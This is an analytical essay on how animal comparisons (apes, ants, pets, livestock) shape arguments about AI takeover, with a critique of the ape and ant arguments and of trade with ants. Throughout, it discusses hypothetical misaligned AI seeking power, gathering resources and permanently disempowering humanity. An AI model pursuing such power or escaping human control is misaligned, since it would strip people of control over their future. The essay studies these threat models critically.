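# Animal Analogies for AI Takeover: How the Choice of Comparison Case Drives the Conclusion

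## What the animal analogies claim and how they are built

Animal analogies for AI takeover are arguments that start from how people treat other animals and draw conclusions about how very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would treat people. Philosophers, computer scientists, novelists and company founders have all used them, mostly to predict how we would be treated by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its makers meant it to have. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over the future that people cannot take back. Misalignment and takeover can each occur without the other, since a misaligned AI may be too weak to take over, and a benevolent AI might still hold power that nobody could remove.

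Most of the analogies use four kinds of animal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both reasoned from great apes, and the physicist Stephen Hawking from ants. The comparison with dogs goes back to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, and the comparison with pets in general to a remark that a journalist attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has pointed to farm animals. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors replaced, though he was writing about jobs, not takeover.

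| Animal | Predicted treatment of people | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and other apes | They lose control, and their fate depends on the more intelligent party | Bostrom, Russell |
| Ants | The AI tramples them when they are in the way and otherwise ignores them | Hawking |
| Dogs and other pets | They live in comfortable dependence | Butler; Minsky, as quoted |
| Livestock and working horses | The AI uses them, then disposes of them | Harari (livestock), Leontief (horses) |

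Humans are the more powerful party in the known case in every row. The verdicts differ because people have treated different animals differently, so the choice of animal largely determines the verdict.

### The parts of an animal argument

The oldest of these arguments is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". It is also one of the easiest to analyze, because Butler explained his reasons. He proposed that machines were evolving much as plants and animals had, only faster. In the course of ages, he wrote, machines would become the superior race, and people would be to them what the horse and the dog are to people.

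The *comparison case* is the known relation that an argument starts from. For Butler, it is the relation between people and their domestic animals (horses, dogs, cattle and sheep). The *target case* is the unknown relation that the argument is about, which for Butler is the one between future machines and future people. The *mapping* is who stands for whom. In Butler's mapping, machines stand for people, and people stand for the animals.

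The next element is the *causal factor*, a feature of the comparison case that helped to produce its outcome. Butler's is mutual dependence. He thought people treat their animals well because they need them, and he asked readers to imagine the terrible loss of human life if Great Britain were cut off from all foreign trade and every animal except man were dead. He argued that machines would be as badly off or worse if mankind vanished, since they need people to help at the birth of their young, feed them, mend them when they are sick and turn their corpses into new machines.

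The last element is the *outcome measure*, the thing predicted. It might be the survival of the species, its numbers, the welfare of individuals, or their control over their own lives. Butler predicts survival and welfare, saying that man will continue to exist and even improve, and will be "probably better off" domesticated than in his present wild state.

Put together, the reasoning runs in four steps:

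1. People treat their domestic animals kindly.
2. They do so because they depend on them.
3. Machines will depend on people in the same way.
4. So machines will probably treat people kindly.

Each of the first three steps can fail without the others. The first relies on Butler's belief that eating meat had added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away. He had no doubt about this, but many readers would dispute it. The second step could be wrong about the cause, since people depend on sheep and still kill them. Butler saw that problem and replied that machines cannot eat us. The third step relies on machines depending entirely on people, which Butler wrote would last only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day was very remote.

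Butler then changed his mind, or appeared to, and ended the letter with a call for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. Nothing about horses or dogs had changed between the two passages, but he was now judging the future by who has control instead of by how well people live. In his last paragraphs people are slaves who tend machines, and their comfort no longer counts for much. It is hard to know how seriously he meant either half, since the letter also looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines, but the same switch recurs in sober writing. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) granted that a superintelligence might look after people as a kind owner looks after a pet. He still called that future a disaster, because a pet is free only for as long as its owner pleases. Two people may therefore agree on every fact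 about dogs and still disagree about whether a dog's life is reassuring or appalling.

### From Butler to the present

Butler returned to the comparison nine years later in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that grew partly out of the letter. The horse and the dog appear again, along with the prediction that man will go on existing and will probably be better off. This time, a fictional writer in the novel attributes this view to the many who seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future", and warns that people may come to rank no higher beside machines than the beasts of the field do beside people. Both the case for comfortable dependence and the main complaint against it were therefore in print before anyone had built an electronic computer.

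The line that later writers quote most often is "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a long article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, published in the American magazine Life on 20 November 1970. Brad Darrach also talked to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Minsky. He describes a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear defences and comes to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He then attributes the line about pets to Minsky, whom he also quotes as saying that once computers got control "we might never get it back" and that people would survive at their sufferance.

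It is uncertain whether Minsky made the pets remark, so the fair description is "attributed to Minsky by Darrach in 1970". Muehlhauser (2016) collected reasons to distrust Darrach's article in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him, but Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy survived. The specific quotation Minsky is on record as denying is a different one, a forecast of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which he later called "made up". None of the accounts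 Muehlhauser collected singles out the pets remark.

The remark has also changed in the retelling. Sparrow presents it as Minsky's answer to a question about humanity's future relationship with computers, but Darrach prints no such question. In Darrach's account, the remark comes directly after the loss of control, and life as a pet is the lucky outcome in a range that extends to the destruction of mankind. People who cite Minsky as having predicted that we will be pets leave out both the "if" and the "might".

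Animal comparisons became much more common after 2014, although the spread is easier to illustrate than to measure. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, compared people under a superintelligence to gorillas under people. In 2015 Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project. The same year Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, and said he did not know. Russell named the ape comparison "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Wozniak argued the least for his comparison, but he was in one way the most candid, because he listed several cases and did not choose among them.

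### Who stands for whom

In the analogies so far, the animal stands for people, but it can also stand for the AI. If the AI is compared to a dog, people keep their own role as breeders, trainers and owners, and the question becomes whether they can shape a powerful creature so that it is safe to live with.

Butler uses both mappings in one letter without remarking on it. He compares humans to dogs when he predicts our future, but he compares machines to livestock when he explains their origin, writing that usefulness to man has done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. A footnote gives the example of a tobacco pipe. The little knob under the bowl once kept the hot pipe off the table, and it shrank to a useless stub as habits changed and makers selected other shapes. People do the selecting in this example, but a few paragraphs later Butler predicts that machines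 will be in charge.

An animal analogy can cast either people or the AI as the animal, and the two versions are easy to confuse because the same fact means something different in each. For example, owners routinely neuter their dogs. This is a warning about what a fond and powerful keeper may do to those in its care if people are the dog, but if the AI is the dog, it is an example of a tool of control that breeders have and AI developers might want. Similarly, the fact that few dogs ever attack their owners is some evidence that selection for tameness works, but someone expecting to become a pet needs to know how owners treat dogs, and can learn almost nothing about that from it. A remark such as "dogs and people get along fine" therefore settles little until the speaker has said which of the two is the AI. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is to check who holds the power in the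 comparison. If that party stands for people, the argument is about controlling AI, and if it stands for AI, the argument is about living under it.

In writing on law and policy, the animal usually stands for the AI. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, surveys 55 analogies for AI. In its one entry for "animal", the animal is the AI system, which can act on its own to some degree but lacks a person's full competence. This raises the questions of whether the system deserves protection from abuse, whether abusing it would coarsen the people who do it, and who is responsible for the harm it causes, especially in war. No entry casts people as the animals. The nearest entries are AI as humanity's successor and AI as a usurper of human decision-making.

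Animals are a small part of the survey. Maas sorts the analogies into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, and what side effects it has. "Animal" is one of ten entries under how people relate to AI, alongside tool, slave, legal entity and "our creation", which covers the idea of AIs as humanity's children. Entries under the other themes include brain, alien, weapon, pollutant and the new electricity. Several of the non-animal analogies could also serve as comparison cases for how a superintelligence would treat us. For example, children who grow up and outdo their parents suggest a gentler answer than ants do. A debate about which animal fits best leaves these cases out.

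Some evidence suggests that the choice of image affects people's opinions. LawAI cites a 2011 study in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures similar to those used in public health. Most of the virus group still favoured law and order, but by a smaller majority. The study covered recommendations about crime rather than expectations about AI, but it is a fair guide to how much to worry about the choice of image, because it suggests that an image can shift opinion without determining it.

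### Explaining, showing possibility, arguing likelihood

How much this matters depends on why the speaker uses the animal. One use is to explain an idea. Hawking's anthill, for example, illustrates that a powerful agent can do great harm without malice, simply because something it does not care about is in the way. A listener who understands this no longer needs the analogy. An analogy used this way only has to make the idea clear without introducing false ones. LawAI holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose, and that seems right for explanation.

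A second use of the analogies is to show that something is possible. The case of gorillas is enough to refute the claim that a less intelligent species could never lose control of its future to a more intelligent one. Other animals fared differently, but this does not weaken the refutation, because more than one outcome can be possible. Dogs, for example, show that dependents can live comfortably. The line attributed to Minsky, with its "if" and its "might", is also a claim about possibility. A single case does not by itself show that the same outcome is possible with AI, because an opponent can argue that some difference prevents it, such as the fact that people will have designed the AI, whereas gorillas did not design people.

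The third use is to argue that an outcome is likely, and this use should be held to a stricter standard than the earlier ones. Butler argued this way when he wrote that it is "reasonable to suppose" that the machines will treat us kindly. Claims of this sort compete with one another. If we measure outcomes by the welfare of individual people, for example, the treatment of ants, of pet dogs and of farmed pigs cannot each be our most probable future. Anyone who argues from one of these cases should explain why they chose it, and why its causal factor should hold between AI and people when the factors behind the rival cases do not. Few speakers do, and Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, has complained that people in this debate choose their analogies selectively.

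People often change how they use a comparison in the middle of a conversation. A speaker brings in ants to explain indifference, and soon everyone is talking as if people will probably be trampled, though nobody has given a reason to expect humans to be treated like ants rather than dogs. The verb usually shows the change. An example is enough to support a claim about what "could" happen, but a claim about what "would" or "will" happen requires a reason to think the chosen animal is the right comparison.

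## Apes: the more intelligent species decides the other's fate

Chimpanzees and gorillas are close relatives of ours and physically stronger than we are, yet whether they keep their forests depends on what people decide. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) sets out this standard view in order to challenge it. On this view, a bat's echolocation or a migrating bird's sense of direction solves one kind of problem, while human intelligence works on nearly all kinds, so people can adapt any environment to themselves. If that is why apes live at our mercy, then we might live at the mercy of anything that surpassed us in general intelligence.

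Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" puts this worry as a question. As worded in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, he asks whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. His question is about control. A gorilla in a well-run reserve may eat well and raise young, but it has no say in whether the reserve stays open. In a Carnegie Council podcast (Russell and Woodson, 2020), Russell said that nobody had offered even a plausible story of how "a less intelligent species, namely us" could control more intelligent machines forever.

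The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its other common name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he warned that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put it more briefly: chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, and people should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

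1. People control the future of the other great apes. When both want the same land, people usually get it.
2. People have this control because they are more intelligent than the other apes. (This is the step that needs intelligence to be the cause of human dominance.)
3. Developers will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than people.
4. Those systems will be agents with large-scale goals, and their goals will conflict with what people want.
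5. So AI systems will gain control of humanity's future, as people have gained control of the apes'.

Ngo defends a hedged version, in which there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

Apes are evidence only for the first two steps. Claims about what developers will build have to rest on facts about machine learning, which is how Ngo argues for them. In the concluding part of *AGI safety from first principles*, he says that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that human desires are too complex and nuanced for the existing tools that shape an AI's goals. Carlsmith's full argument does not need apes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays it out claim by claim: AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion; they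 make plans and understand what power would do for those plans; some of them are misaligned and seek power; and in the end they permanently disempower humanity. The apes add some plausibility to one step of this argument, the step from superior ability to control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses chimpanzees more narrowly, to test arguments against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond the human level. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to an essay by François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, arguing that such an explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky asked whether each of Chollet's arguments would also rule out human beings. Chollet had pointed out, for instance, that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky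 answered that, by that logic, the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets would prove that no human can walk on the Moon. Chollet had also written that a brain is only one piece of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. That is true of chimpanzees as well, and it did not stop people from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

These replies use the chimpanzee only to refute claims of impossibility. The claim that AI will probably dominate people as people dominate apes depends heavily on whether intelligence is what made people dominant.

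### Chimpanzees do not rule over leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that Yudkowsky's comparison is a sample of one. If greater intelligence brought control, we should see this in other pairs of species too. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, but they do not reshape the landscape for their own purposes, and their encounters with these cats fairly often end in a chimpanzee's death. The writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others.

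In other pairs of species, the more intelligent one does not decide the other's fate. Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts note that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty for his own argument, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do. Yet people don't regard crows as the dominant species in a forest. Adding gorillas and orangutans as supporting examples does not help the argument much, because humans are the dominant species in each of those pairs.

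So the general rule that the smarter species wins is false, but a weaker rule is still possible. The LessWrong writer suggests that a qualitative divide separates people from all other animals, and that only a difference across that divide brings control. Leopards, moths and mice are no evidence against this, because every animal in those comparisons is on the same side. Under the weaker rule, a believer in the ape argument has to show more than that AI will be smarter than people, since a chimpanzee is smarter than a leopard but does not control it. They have to show that there is a further divide, with AI on the far side of it. The writer regards that as an open question on which nobody has good grounds for 90 percent confidence.

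One commenter on the post objected for a different reason, arguing that the cleverer party has no advantage in many conflicts. The commenter's example was the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used to explain why animals so often settle disputes without a serious fight. When two animals want the same resource, a Hawk always fights for it and a Dove gives way. If an injury would hurt an animal more than the resource would help it, a population of only Hawks does badly because its members keep injuring each other, and the two strategies end up coexisting. The same game describes two drivers heading straight at each other. A driver who visibly cannot swerve beats one who thinks the matter through, so a less intelligent party can win by committing first.

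This is a fair point against treating every conflict as a game of chess, but it only helps a weaker party that can do real damage to the stronger one. Apes have never been able to threaten human civilisation. People could threaten an AI that still depended on their power stations and data centres, so the ape case may be too gloomy in this respect, at least early on.

### Human power came late, and through culture

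If a divide separates people from other animals, its timing is hard to explain by bigger brains, the obvious candidate. One commenter on the LessWrong post gives rough dates: *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago, the first known city about 9,000 years ago and modern-style writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. On those figures, people spent about 94 percent of their history without farms. Another commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power then grew through cultural evolution rather than an increase in innate intelligence.

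The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. As a commenter summarises it, people are unusually good at learning by imitation and learn from unusually large groups, so useful practices build up over many lifetimes, including some that no individual could have invented. European explorers had brains as good as the locals', but when stranded in unfamiliar country they often died unless local people taught them how to live there. Small populations that became isolated sometimes lost complex technology, such as boats, that their ancestors had known how to make. Even scholars who credit intelligence with human dominance tend to add this qualification. *The Selfish Machine* reports that people and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of mammal mass, and attributes our dominance to intelligence, "in particular collective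 intelligence".

Brains mattered too. In Henrich's own account, learned techniques such as cooking made it possible to live with a smaller gut and a larger brain, and larger brains could then learn more techniques. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI reply that hominid brains kept growing for the last few million years, which suggests that larger brains remained an advantage. Chollet claims that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that the visual cortex does not develop properly without light either, and nobody infers that it contributes nothing to sight. Chimpanzees have had the same few million years as our ancestors and have not built up anything like human culture, so something about human beings made it possible.

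One explanation Ngo considers in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is that culture only becomes worth having once animals copy each other accurately enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first failure comes on average at handover number 1/(1 − *p*). That is the tenth handover with 90 percent accuracy, the twentieth with 95 percent, and the hundredth with 99 percent. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make a skill last many times longer, which gives later generations more chances to improve on it. So what looks like a sharp divide may come from a smooth improvement in copying accuracy.

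The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers another explanation, which makes a sudden leap by AI less likely. Evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for making technology or passing on knowledge, so there may have been easy improvements that had not yet evolved, and human ability rose sharply once they did. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find such improvements as they go. Ngo doubts that they will find them all, because people design modern AI systems only at a high level and leave the details to an automatic training process that they understand poorly. He suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. He put the chance that developers will keep finding every simple and powerful change at 30 percent, which he called very rough.

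Their disagreement is mostly about speed, which matters because people would have more time to react to an AI that overtook them gradually. But gradual change doesn't guarantee safety. Humans gained control over apes over thousands of years, and that control is as complete as if they had gained it quickly.

### Whether the step can happen twice

The cultural story leads to a more radical objection, that a species, or a planet, can take the decisive step only once. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, identifies two "zero-to-one" differences between people and chimpanzees. One is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and build sciences from them. The other is cumulative technology. Many animals use tools, and some shape them, but only people improve on their ancestors' inventions. People went from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets, and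 though they can make those predictions more accurate, they cannot go from nothing to something again. Vinding thinks the same holds for evolutionary biology, external memory such as books, and the harnessing of energy. On this view, an AI would extend all of these without repeating the original leap.

He concludes that an advanced AI would not baffle people as much as we baffle chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Hanson adds that people have whole sciences of mind, which they could apply to minds much more capable than their own.

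Vinding uses chess to challenge a related picture, in which animals and people sit on a single scale of intelligence, the village idiot and Einstein are close together near the top of the known range, and AI will end up hundreds of points higher. Chess has a real scale, the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score. In Vinding's figures, an early beginner rates about 300, an "expert" 2000 to 2199, and the best human ever, Magnus Carlsen, reached 2882. Estimates put the best possible chess machine at about 3600. Human players therefore span about 2,580 points, with only about 720 between Carlsen and the best possible play. Computers also took more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, by which time they had about a million times more computing power.

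These figures date from 2020, and the ceiling of 3,600 is the least certain because it is an estimate of play that nobody has seen. The illustration still holds up well as a claim about rating points, since the comparison does not depend much on the exact ceiling. If the true ceiling were 4,000, the gap above Carlsen would be about 1,120 points, still less than half the gap below him. The ceiling would have to exceed 5,460 for the gap above him to be the larger one.

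It is much less comforting as a claim about power, because the room above the best human may be small on the Elo scale but is still enough for the best human to lose almost every time. Under the Elo formula, a player who is *D* points behind can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 720 points, that is about 0.016, or a point and a half in a hundred games. The climb from novice to champion also doesn't have to be slow. The MIRI reply cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself and was far better than any human after three days.

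Vinding's argument about understanding has the same weakness. Knowing how a chess engine works, even in detail, does not help anyone beat it. In Yudkowsky's best example, which does not involve apes, someone in 1517 who saw the design for a modern air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because the design relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody then knew. People in 1517 had already crossed Vinding's two divides, symbolic language and cumulative technology, yet later people could do things they could not have foreseen, so large differences in power do not require a new zero-to-one step.

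Vinding says his essay is not an argument for complacency. He mainly disputes the idea of one machine suddenly outstripping everyone else. He argues that if human power came from networks of people and their tools over thousands of years, a better "brain" in a single machine may achieve less on its own than the chimpanzee comparison suggests.

### What could put AI across a new divide

Those who answer the cultural objection usually accept its premise that people dominate because they accumulate and share knowledge. They then ask how well AI can do the same, and point out that software has several advantages.

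Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, as a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes, but a trained AI can be copied in seconds or minutes. Yudkowsky makes the same contrast, pointing out that each new human has to start from scratch because nobody can paste knowledge from one brain into another. In Ngo's chain of learners, copying a program would pass on a skill with very close to 100 percent accuracy, so the skill need never die out.

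AI can also think faster than people. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. It would do a year's worth of thinking in about 32 seconds. Another commenter imagines waking for only one day every month while everyone else carries on as normal. After a few such days, the sleeper would probably be overwhelmed by what had happened in between, even though the speed difference is only about thirty to one.

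Language models also train on more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and a system with expert knowledge of every field could apply a result from one to a problem in another without waiting years for somebody to notice the connection. Ngo expects these advantages to reinforce each other, and argues in *AGI safety from first principles* that copying, cultural learning among AIs and AIs' ability to improve AI will all be important on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence.

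The LessWrong writer accepted most of this but was still not convinced. AI can very likely accumulate knowledge much better than people can, but people do accumulate it, whereas chimpanzees barely do. It is not obvious that being better at this matters as much as being able to do it at all. Another participant pointed out that language models have so far taken their knowledge from human writing. A developer in 1950 with today's methods and computers, but no internet to train on, might not have got very far. But an AI that has absorbed the human record keeps it and can add to it.

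It seems that a new divide is possible and that what is known about software gives specific reasons to expect one. The comparison with chimpanzees provides the idea that such divides exist and one example of what happens to those left behind, but no way to estimate how likely the next one is.

### More intelligent on what scale?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call AI "more intelligent" than people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think it doesn't, on one common meaning of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so equally reasonable scoring methods could give the same system very different scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman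 at some tasks, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. They consider this much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything.

If they are right, the third step of the ape argument has no precise meaning as it stands. Chollet raised a version of this objection in his essay, which Yudkowsky summarised as the claim that people are not absolutely smarter than octopuses. Yudkowsky replied that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and that anyone who dislikes calling that difference "intelligence" may call it something else.

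Two parties can be impossible to rank overall but easy to rank on the tasks that decide who is in charge. According to Vinding, chimpanzees have better working memory than people and beat them at some video games, but this has not helped them keep control of the forest. People therefore did not need to be ahead on everything to gain control, and AI would not need to be either. Carlsmith avoids the problem of overall ranking by naming the tasks: research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Ngo similarly writes of the tasks by which people "maintain and exert" control. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also give a reason not to be too reassured by AI blunders. They argue that a bizarre failure on one task does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it.

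The objection does rule out any argument that simply extends a line from mouse to chimpanzee to human to AI. As the AI Impacts page observes, a calculator is better than everyone at sums but dominates nobody, so it matters which abilities are in question. To meet all these objections, the second step of the argument would have to be something like "people control the apes because people are far better at building up knowledge and acting on it together". This claim is much easier to defend than "the smarter species wins", though less catchy.

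### How the stronger party then behaves

If AI does end up in the position people now hold, the next question is how it would treat people, and those who agree on the ape comparison have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 LessWrong post by someone who works on advanced AI, presents the comparison as good news. The writer expects a sufficiently capable AI with very broad knowledge to see people as its precursors and to identify with them, somewhat as people identify with chimpanzees. The writer also expects such an AI to want to preserve itself, to count people as part of what it is preserving, and therefore to act benevolently towards them. According to the post, people have to put effort into designing systems that are capable of this.

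The first reply was that chimps do not have a lot of rights. The writer answered by citing Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent her life working on chimpanzees' behalf. The critic responded that unusual intelligence was not what set Goodall apart, and that top mathematicians do not consistently become conservationists. The writer explained that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, and that a superintelligence might not have this limit. Another critic thought this missed the point, because people care about other things much more than they care about chimpanzees, and would happily give up some of the animals' welfare, numbers and self-determination to get them. Anyone who accepts the comparison should therefore expect a takeover to go badly for us.

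Much of the exchange is a dispute about how well people treat chimpanzees. The optimist judges this by the most sympathetic human being and the survival of the species, while the critics consider ordinary people and a longer list of outcomes. The critics are more convincing, because an argument from how people treat chimpanzees has to include the people who do not care about them, and the number of wild apes has fallen despite Goodall's work. The critics also point out that people identify with each other far more than with any ape and are still often cruel to each other, so identification does not guarantee care.

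The critic who brought up the trade-offs called the cases "not closely analogous", partly because people will build a superintelligence, whereas apes did not build people. Carlsmith notes the same difference, which could help people if they use their head start to shape AI's goals.

The ape case supports the possibility of losing control, even without a war or any plan to bring it about. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen afterward. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) lists four ways in which people deal with animals: domestication, experimentation, companionship and consumption. People have treated chimpanzees in most of these ways, using them in medical research, keeping them as pets and hunting them for meat, and have also set aside reserves for them. These people were about equally intelligent and had about the same power over the chimpanzees, but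 they wanted different things from them. To predict how an AI in control would treat people, one would need to know what it wanted, and the ape case provides no evidence about that.

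## Ants and other animals that people mostly ignore

Writers compare humans to ants when they discuss what a powerful AI would do to us if it had no feelings about us either way. They agree that people are indifferent to ants, but they draw opposite conclusions. Some argue that an indifferent AI would destroy us, as builders destroy anthills that are in their way, while others argue that it would leave us alone, as people do with nearly all of the world's ants.

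Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the first argument in a Reddit Q&A in October 2015. A teacher had asked how to represent his views to students who picture the danger as evil machines out of *The Terminator*. Hawking replied that the real risk is competence, not malice, and that it is "too bad for the ants" if a hydroelectric project will flood their anthill. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the reply in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

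Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, argues in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, so he expects superintelligent AIs to be mostly interested in one another. He adds that people don't kill ants just because ants are less intelligent, and estimates that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

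Both men describe real human behaviour, but Hawking is talking about one colony and Schmidhuber about ants in general. A dam can drown every colony in a valley and make almost no difference to the world's ants, since most of them live where nobody is building. The two conclusions therefore depend on an unstated guess about how much of the Earth the AI's projects would cover. Most people would be left alone, as most ants are, if its dams and factories took up a small part of the Earth, but we would all be in the position of Hawking's colony if they took up most of it. The way people treat ants doesn't show which is more likely.

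Hawking did give a reason for expecting large projects. Another questioner, a biologist, objected that species compete for resources because evolution selected them for reproducing, and that an AI might have no such drive. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goals. But he added, crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goals were, because both would help it achieve them. The flooded anthill illustrates what could happen, and this claim, which doesn't depend on the comparison with ants, gives a reason to expect it.

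### Why people do not trade with ants

Some people hope that a powerful AI would find it worthwhile to trade with us. A common reply is "We don't trade with ants", meaning that ants have nothing we want, and if they did, we could just take it. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that this is wrong about ants, and that the real reason we don't trade with them would not apply to AI and people.

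She starts with what ants could do for us. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks and check pipes inside walls for leaks. They could also leave our kitchens before we kill them. People can take almost none of this by force, because the value is in the ants' work. Robbing a colony would yield some dirt and a few crumbs.

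Next, Grace considers whether we could afford to pay them. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To estimate what they could do in return, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that this is more than the weight of the crumbs dropped in a small cafeteria, so the ants could keep its floor clean for $5 a day. She found that human cleaners charge $35 an hour, so $5 would buy less than nine minutes of their work.

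The two halves of the estimate do not quite match, because a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must gather much more than 70 grams. The colony on the carcass therefore seems to have far fewer than a million members and would need less food, so the mistake probably makes the ants look like worse value than they are.

So people would gain from trading with ants. Grace argues that this trade doesn't happen because we cannot tell ants what we want done or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the concepts they would need, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Still, some trades would need very little communication. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off.

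AI can talk to us, so this obstacle would not apply. Grace argues that two parties can trade without sharing all of the smarter party's concepts, even if a superintelligence's ideas are as far beyond us as ours are beyond ants. Being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would accomplish a lot. She concedes that people may be worse off than ants in one respect, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She notes that this may happen after AI becomes very powerful, in which case people would keep some niche uses for a while.

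### What talking would not fix

Some readers of Grace's essay doubted that communication is the main obstacle to trading with ants. Ants that understood a request to leave the house might be back in a week, because they do not plan ahead. Instructing a worker who needs every step spelled out can also take more effort than the job is worth. People might be that kind of worker for an AI that thinks much faster than they do.

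Communication also makes deception possible. People already know some of the signals that ants respond to, and they mostly use this knowledge to trick ants into eating poison. A shared language does not prevent the stronger party from taking what it wants, either. Grace is right that we cannot force ants to clean pipes, but that is partly because ants cannot understand orders. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and they used language to command them rather than to hire them.

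Even a deal that gives ants honey for leaving a kitchen assumes that people would respect the ants' bargaining position. Many householders would call the ants' demand extortion, because they think the ants have no right to be there. An AI that had claimed some land might take the same view of the people living on it. It might also not trust people enough to employ them, since a workforce may not be worth having if one person in a hundred tries to smash the machines.

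Another objection is that trade lasts only as long as people are useful. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that almost every problem has a more efficient solution than using people. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. They add that a superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could build AI minds that were more varied than people and used less energy.

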